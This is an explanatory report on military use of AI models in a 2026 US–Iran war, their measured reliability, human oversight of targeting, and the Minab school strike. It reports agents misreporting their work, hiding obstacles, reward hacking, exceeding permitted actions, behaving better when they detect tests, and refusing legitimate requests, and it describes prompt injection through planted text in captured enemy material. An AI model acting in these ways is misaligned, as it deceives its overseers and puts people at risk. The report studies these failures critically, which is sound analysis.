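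The details come from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the military used Claude in the war. According to The Decoder's summary, *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post then reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Sources told Lyngaas that tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. In October, former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts gave language models satellite images and drone footage from Maven. According to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, which retells the BBC's report, the analysts wanted help identifying targets and writing summaries for their superiors.

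Defense One disputes that Claude recommended targets. It describes Claude as an add-on that makes Maven easier to operate and helps its other parts work together. Defense One's main reason is that Maven could already combine data and assess damage before language models existed.

The two accounts may describe the same work. Suppose an officer asks for the radar sites near a port, ranked by importance. Claude turns the request into a database search, older software returns the sites, and Claude ranks them and writes a line about each. One observer could say Claude produced a target list, while another could say it was only the interface. Either way, Claude's ranking could affect which sites the officer looks at first.

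In June 2026 Stanley made a sworn statement about the war in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies the data centres behind xAI's Grok. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes him as saying that Maven enabled forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that he called this a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

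The government filed the sworn statement to get the lawsuit dismissed, so it had good reason to stress Grok's importance, though a sworn statement normally deserves more weight than an anonymous source. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Michael's remark about a single vendor, and the 2,000 targets are again about the total for the entire US campaign at that point. Perhaps Grok handled a small share of the work early in the war. Anthropic can't clear this up, because it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

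Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had since replaced Claude in Maven with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with some whose weights are public. He said the change hadn't disrupted operations. A Marine colonel had already said on March 20 that his service wouldn't use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

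### Conley's bots

The most specific official account of AI in the war has little to do with choosing targets. It appears in the transcript of a May 12 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command* (2026), where Senator Elissa Slotkin asked four special operations commanders how they were then using AI in warfare.

Lt. Gen. Conley said that on the first day of the war, a small team realised that MQ-9 drones and other aircraft were in danger over Iran. The intelligence that could warn the crews was top secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone crew's control station. The team's AI bots delivered a secret-level version two to three seconds after a detection. Conley said this put humans "on the loop" instead of in the process the whole time.

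He told the senators he had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but he gave no number. He didn't name the model or say how often the bots made mistakes. A bot could fail by revealing a secret source or by cutting a detail that the crew needed.

Even so, this is a strong case for speed. A missile warning is worthless after 20 minutes, and a false alarm may lead only to a detour. The case is weaker when software proposes something to bomb, because an error can kill people and a building will usually still be there half an hour later.

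Conley also described a tool that helps analysts share what they find in drone video within seconds rather than the hours it could normally take. Another commander, Lt. Gen. Lawrence Ferguson, said Army special operations used AI most to predict when helicopters need maintenance. Rear Adm. Walter Allman, who leads the Navy's special operations force, described a use closer to target selection. He said, without giving an example or result, that AI was bringing "some benefits" to "persona targeting", which included understanding networks of people and adding to a library of "potential associates".

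### Speed, staffing and the missing numbers

AI has probably made parts of targeting much faster and less labour-intensive. Conley gave before-and-after times for one task, and the 18th Airborne Corps used a small cell to do work that had once taken a very large staff. The size of the gain for targeting as a whole is much less clear.

Sankar reported the largest gain. He said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four, or a thousandfold. Probasco's comparison implies a hundredfold cut in staff, and the anonymous official in Manson's book implied a fiftyfold gain in speed. These figures measure different things, and they come from people who built, bought or used the system, or from a study that relied on their accounts. Planning 1,000 strikes in four hours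 also leaves one person about 14 seconds per strike, so either other people must be doing much of the checking or the four hours don't include it.

Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether the faster process is as accurate as the old one. These include how often computer vision mislabels objects in combat, how many proposed targets people reject, and how many strikes hit something other than what planners intended. To judge AI's part in the errors, an outsider would also need to know which targets it proposed.

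Information on civilian harm is especially limited. In May, Cooper told senators that Central Command had investigated only one allegation of civilian harm in the war, the strike on a school in Minab, according to Medill. He said there was "no way" he could corroborate claims that other schools or medical facilities had been hit. At the same hearing, he confirmed that his command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, UPI (2026) reported.

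## How reliable frontier models are for military work

The Pentagon's error rates aren't public, so most of the evidence on reliability comes from civilian tests, which use coffee mugs, spreadsheets and shared computer files. The versions of frontier models on classified networks may behave differently from the commercial ones, but the weaknesses the tests measure would also matter in a military headquarters.

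### Invented facts

A language model can produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model about a building in a port. It replies that the enemy has used the ground floor as a command post since June, and it cites a report by number. An officer who looks for the report will find out if it doesn't exist, but the error is harder to catch if the report is real and describes the building next door.

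In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, writes that a legal citation invented by a model is a nuisance for a company, but the same kind of error is lethal in a theatre of operations.

Performance on legal work gives a rough idea of how far the models still have to go. In the Harvey LAB-AA test, a model must find the relevant facts across several documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief. One material factual error, such as an invented citation, means a score of zero. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). That would mean Fable, one of the strongest models available, failed more than half the time. A submission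 can also fail by missing a requirement, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the models invent things.

### Different answers to the same question

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and asked them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. The best of them reached 92.4% on that stricter measure.

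Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because they were hard for models. They included a seed question only if at least one of five models from last spring failed it at least once in four attempts. Models would probably score better on a random set of easy questions.

Another test is closer to what a staff officer does. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, has them answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. A logistics officer who needs to work out from a dozen reports how much fuel a brigade used last month has a similar task. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports.

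Someone who asks only once can't see this variation. If the night shift asks how many air-defence launchers remain near a bridge, the model might answer six, then answer nine when the day shift asks the same question about the same files. Asking several times and comparing the answers would expose this kind of error, but not one that the model makes every time.

### Weak vision

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. A military equivalent might be counting the trucks with cold engines in a thermal image of a truck park.

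Models did far worse on a harder visual test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) covers 85 puzzles, many of which involve counting things such as faces, regions or tangled loops. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them, the best result among six models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. No model solved any of the five tangled-loop puzzles, while the people solved them all. Both companies have released newer models since that test in July.

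These results apply if analysts give satellite images to a general-purpose model, as they reportedly did during the war with Iran. A frontier model that can prove theorems could still miscount launchers, which could reasonably surprise its users. The results don't apply directly to most of the detection in Maven, which relies on specialised computer vision.

### Instructions planted in source material

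A model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction from its user. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the model will read. Companies mostly face this risk from emails and web pages, but the military has a bigger problem because its analysts routinely read the enemy's material. An enemy who expects American staff to run the contents of captured phones or social media posts through a model could add a line telling it to report that a missile unit has left the area.

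Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, opened a public tracker of AI safety tests on December 1. It funds the public tests itself but also does private evaluations for AI labs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

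Models whose weights are public generally did worse on Gray Swan's test. Palantir says Maven now uses some of them. The Pentagon or Palantir may have added protections that the test doesn't cover.

The best models have probably improved a great deal. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection attacks better than its rivals, but a strong attack still succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan has changed its test since then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They still show that the risk grows quickly with repeated attempts, and a hostile intelligence service could make more than 15.

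### Unwanted refusals

Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, as commercial Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model could also refuse a military doctor who needs to treat casualties and asks how a particular nerve agent affects the body.

Models seem to rarely refuse questions about strategy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy to eight models about 380,000 times in total. The Chinese model GLM had the most refusals and invalid answers combined, but it refused only five times in more than 47,000 responses.

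A refusal is also easier to notice than an invented report, so the doctor knows to look elsewhere, though that may take time a casualty doesn't have. Updates make refusals harder to predict, because a request that worked with one version might fail with the next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes the company as saying that it adjusted both models' "refusal boundaries" for high-risk requests after the models became easier to trick.

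### Agents that cut corners

An agent can fail in ways that a chatbot can't, because it carries out a task and then reports on its own work. For example, an officer might tell an agent to compare 40 proposed targets with the no-strike list when the file containing the list won't open. A good agent would stop and explain the problem, but a bad one would report that it had checked all 40 targets and found no conflicts.

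OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

Gray Swan tests for outright cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, where an agent appears to reach its goal without properly doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with each variant run five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting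 it.

The results vary enormously. These come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from press reports of it:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
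| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Pentagon's vendors are at both ends of the range. Google's models alone run from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of company.

Even the best cheating rate could be too high for some work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", since agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If agents across a command met 1,000 such opportunities daily, a rate of 0.8% would mean about eight dishonest results a day, which could be tolerable in expense reports but hardly in checks against a no-strike list.

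Other tests give different numbers for the same models. On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating is 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Claude does much better than Grok on both tests, but neither measures how often either model would cheat in a military headquarters. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour.

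Clear rules don't always prevent cheating, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run as cheating if a model goes outside a test's permitted scope or does something the rules expressly prohibit. Its researchers didn't prompt any model to cheat, and they treat their figures as lower bounds because their automated monitor may miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises but carried them out anyway.

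### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how models behave as strategists. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

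The models reached for nuclear weapons often:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and the accident rule produced both of GPT-5.2's cases by raising already extreme choices to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

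Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. If the effect is real, it is worrying for military users, who are often short of time.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested models on single decisions rather than whole games. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model had to advise a real nuclear-armed state and choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

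The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% of the time when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since nuclear states have different doctrines. The rate rose by up to eight percentage points when added sentences said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a nuclear strike.

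The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often.

Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more readily than those in the CSIS test. The two studies used mostly different models, but the difference in their design probably explains much of the gap. In Payne's games, a model played against another model for up to 40 turns, and every game ended with a winner. A model that is losing such a game has a reason to gamble that a model answering a single question, as in the CSIS test, does not have.

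In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had already found that most models escalated, often suddenly, in wargames among invented countries. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, could change a model's decision. All three teams tested models that are now long out of date.

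A serious objection to all of these studies is that answering a wargame prompt differs from working in a real headquarters, where staff would give the model documents, ask it follow-up questions and argue over its suggestions, and a commander would decide. The United States has said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues accept much of the objection, writing that single multiple-choice questions are "not an approximation of use". Their answer options left out ordinary steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. They also had no human answers to the same scenarios, so it is unknown whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent.

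The rates of nuclear use are therefore a poor guide to what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The inconsistency between runs is more informative, because it doesn't depend much on whether the scenario is realistic. A planner who asks a model for courses of action usually sees only one set of answers, so if a nuclear threat appears in some runs and not others, chance affects which options the commander considers.

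### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. This applies to specialised computer vision as much as to frontier models. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Suppose a detector searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers. It finds 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of other objects, and one object in every 1,000 is a launcher. If it looks at 100,000 objects:

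- 100 of them are launchers, and it flags 95.
- 99,900 are something else, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, or 999.
- That makes 1,094 flags, of which 95 are right. 95 ÷ 1,094 is about 0.087, or roughly 9%.

The detector flags more than ten trucks, sheds or buses for every launcher it flags. It still classifies about 99% of the 100,000 objects correctly because it ignores nearly all of those that aren't launchers, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate.

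A second source helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. If radio intercepts had the same error rates and staff used them to check all 1,094 flags, staff would confirm about 90 of the 95 launchers (95%) and about 10 of the 999 other objects (1%). About 90 of the 100 remaining flags would then be right, but the process would miss about ten launchers in 100 instead of five.

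| Method | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Detector and an independent source | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Detector and a source that repeats half its false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |

The last row shows what happens when both sources make the same mistakes. An inflatable decoy that fools a satellite may well fool a drone's camera too. A language model that summarises the detector's output and agrees with it isn't a second source, however confident the summary sounds. An analyst can provide a real check only with other evidence and enough time to look at it.

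The result also depends on where the military uses the detector. At a known missile base, where one object in ten might be a launcher, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In a trial where half the objects were launchers, the figure would be 99%. Such a trial would badly mislead commanders about how the detector would perform over a whole country. The problem may be worse when software searches for people instead of vehicles, because very few people in a large database will be lawful targets.

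### Good enough to use now?

Some people conclude from these results that the models are improving fast enough to field now, and the pace of improvement does support them. After a cheating incident in July that involved the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, overstepped its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that the Pentagon spent a year testing would be obsolete by the time troops got it, and they would have used something worse in the meantime. People make mistakes too, so it is fairer to compare a model with a tired analyst than with perfection.

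Others think that even rare errors are unacceptable when they can kill the wrong people. The former official in the Cipher Brief calls "good enough" a liability in national security. Even if models improve on average, a particular new version may not be safer, as the GPT-6.2 models' failure to report obstacles shows. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often, because a more capable model could cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect.

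Good test results may be becoming less trustworthy. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in actual use. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

The case for fielding models now is convincing for uses such as drafting and Conley's warnings to aircrews. It is much weaker for choosing targets, where the military would need evidence that a model makes fewer serious errors than the people and software it replaces.

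The former official proposes using general models to organise a workflow, and narrower tools that have passed tests for a specific job to do the parts that matter most. This fits the evidence well, since frontier models are much better with text than with pictures. The proposal would also mean approving a model separately for each use and repeating at least some of the tests whenever the vendor updates it. That would require a lot of testing, because new models are due to reach troops within 30 days of release.

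## Whether people can still judge when AI sets the pace

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", and that AI "is not making lethal decisions", Lyngaas reported. This may well be literally true, since in the public accounts of Maven a person approves each strike. But a person can approve a strike without having judged it. An officer who accepts 300 proposals in a shift has formally made 300 decisions, even if approving them all automatically would have produced the same results.

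Suppose software proposes bombing a warehouse because it stores missiles. The officer's approval is a real decision only if the officer has:

- Time: enough minutes to look at the evidence and not just the summary.
- Independent information: a recent image or a human source, for example, that doesn't repeat what the software already used.
- Authority to refuse: the power to say no, or "not yet", without having to win an argument with a superior first.
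- Understanding of the system's limits: knowledge of which errors the software catches and which it lets through.

These are practical conditions, not a legal test. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that isolated AI mistakes are less worrying than how AI changes the conditions in which officers and lawyers use their judgment.

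### What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of war puts its duties on people. The person who approves a strike must not target civilians (distinction) and must weigh any harm to them against the military gain (proportionality). They must also take precautions, which means doing what is feasible to check that the target is military, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out not to be military. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

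What counts as "feasible" depends heavily on the circumstances of the attack, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. A crew with a missile coming at it can check much less than a staff planning a strike for next month, and the law allows for that and sets no minimum time for checks. It also judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time, so a mistake isn't automatically a violation.

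Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. A commander who knows that a tool never checks the age of an image can hardly claim to have relied on it to do so.

The law makes commanders responsible but places no other explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI. Software may find the target, rank it, match it with a bomb and draft the legal assessment. A Pentagon official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Holding these people responsible gives a court someone to blame, but it doesn't ensure that they had any means of judging the software's output.

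Proportionality is probably the hardest duty to pass to a machine. Software can estimate that a strike on a radar would kill three people next door, but more data can't settle whether the radar is worth three lives. Experts told Lyngaas that people should never hand over that judgment.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models make it worse, because the models' recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates and ranked targets.

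Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on a national security task, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people followed the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their overconfidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

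The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong, so the effect may be a different size in a targeting cell. The pattern is still a bit worrying for the Pentagon, which has introduced more than a million people to generative AI within a year, many of whom must now know a little about it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of error that matter a great deal in targeting. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The researchers called missing such a problem an error of omission. Students made an error of commission when they followed a recommendation that the gauges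 showed to be wrong, which they did about two times in three.

A targeting staff would make an error of commission if it struck a bus because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission if it struck an outdated target because the software raised no warning. Errors of omission are easier to overlook because there is no bad recommendation to question.

The same researchers looked for remedies in 2000. Making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. This supports the Pentagon's position, because commanders are held accountable for their strikes. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

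The participants were students using simple alarms 25 years ago, and trained officers might do better. But the result about crews is a reason not to assume that more approvals make a strike safer. A lawyer and a commander reading the same screen could easily miss the same thing.

### How many minutes each target gets

The time available for each target follows from simple arithmetic:

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) ÷ targets per day

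The table below uses published figures for the number of targets, which are the Iran campaign's average of about 340 a day, its first-day total of about 1,000, and the 5,000 a day claimed for Maven. Central Command hasn't said how many people reviewed targets, so the numbers of reviewers are assumptions. The table also assumes that one person reviews each target on the day of the strike and that each reviewer works 12 hours without a break.

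| Targets per day | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 11 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | 43 seconds | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

The middle column assumes 20 reviewers, roughly the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, though not everyone in the cell would be a reviewer. With 20 reviewers, the campaign's average pace would have left a fair amount of time for each decision. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people who did nothing else would each have 72 seconds per decision.

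The real figures could be lower or higher. Staff also have to review targets they end up rejecting. If they looked at five candidates for every one they struck, 340 strikes would mean 1,700 reviews, and 20 people would have about eight minutes for each review. If two people had to review every target separately, each would have about four minutes per target.

One can also estimate the staff needed from the time each check takes. Suppose that opening the latest satellite image, comparing it with an older one, searching for the building's name and consulting the no-strike list takes 30 minutes. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would then take 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. A combatant command could find 42 people, so it could carefully review that many targets. But the review would take far more labour than the planning, since Palantir's chief technology officer said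 one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours.

The weakest assumption is that review happens on the day of the strike. Planners may have had months to examine each target they prepared before the war, but the information could go out of date between the review and the strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. About 260 pupils were in class that Saturday morning, according to the Asser Institute. The school stands next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been part of it more than a decade earlier, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times summary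 of a Bloomberg investigation.

#### How many people died

The counts differ, and most come from Iranian authorities. The table draws on Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), and *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times.

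| Who reported it | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, March 3 | Not given | At least 110 pupils |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of the dead |
| Minab's prosecutor, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, October | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor gave the most detailed count, which he called final. It included 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician at a nearby clinic, and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The judiciary's earlier figures don't add up, since 66 boys and 54 girls make 120, not 110. Some American reports wrongly described all 168 dead as children.

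In March the US government had not confirmed any toll, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the figures because they all came from the regime. But Bloomberg's later count of children is close to the prosecutor's. The best estimate seems to be slightly more than 150 dead, including about 120 children.

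#### Who did it, and with what information

President Trump at first blamed Iran. But the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have that missile, as ProPublica reported. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

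Later reports suggest that parts of the US government had the information they needed to avoid the mistake. An analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times story. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

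Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources showed a school there. But a reviewer who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Someone needed to compare new images with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that.

A United Nations fact-finding mission went further on September 17. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at and had not strayed from the base next door. The mission concluded that the US acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, but did not say that the US knew it was attacking pupils. It called the failure to identify the school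 "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In the leaked explanation, by contrast, the building was on the list because of old data about the base. Both could be true, since a report that a commander was there would be easier to believe if the building was still marked as military. The mission's findings are not binding, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

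#### Whether AI played a part

Nobody has shown publicly that AI chose the school or mistook it for a military building. Press reports say that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but they don't show that the school was among them. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

Bloomberg's sources described a less direct role for AI, saying the Pentagon's investigators found that "over-reliance" on it had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old images. According to the Hindustan Times, officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

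These accounts fit together fairly well. If the officials are right, the software made no wrong recommendations, but people stopped looking for a kind of error they thought it would catch. That would be an error of omission, which neither training nor a second crew member reduced in the cockpit experiments. It would also mean that staff misunderstood the limits of their most important tool.

The evidence for this is still thin, consisting of anonymous officials' descriptions of a report that the Pentagon hasn't published. Opinio Juris argues that AI could have made existing failures worse without having created the bad intelligence. That is plausible but doesn't establish that AI did so here.

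AI wasn't the only source of haste. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and they pointed to cuts in the staff who protect civilians. Those teams help commanders check that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists. Hegseth had cut them by 90%, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. A larger team might well have asked for a new image, whatever software the planners used.

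The reported warnings raise a different problem, because the people who gave them apparently couldn't stop the strike. A reviewer with time and good information may still have no authority to take a target off the list. Representative Thomas Massie's September resolution to impeach Hegseth also accuses him of removing the military's most senior lawyers, who provided independent legal oversight. Lawyers who saw that happen may be slower to object, though there is no public evidence that a lawyer kept quiet about Minab.

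#### The unpublished report

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." According to KEYT, lawmakers say the investigator submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held it. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, while officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

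No report had appeared by early December. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. The report matters beyond this one strike because the investigators could presumably see what Maven displayed, who looked at it and for how long, and those facts would test Hegseth's claim better than any laboratory experiment.

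### The September hearing

On September 16, 2026, the day before the UN mission reported, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Critics warned that targeting could move faster than people can authenticate what the software gives them, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), a Military Times report on the hearing.

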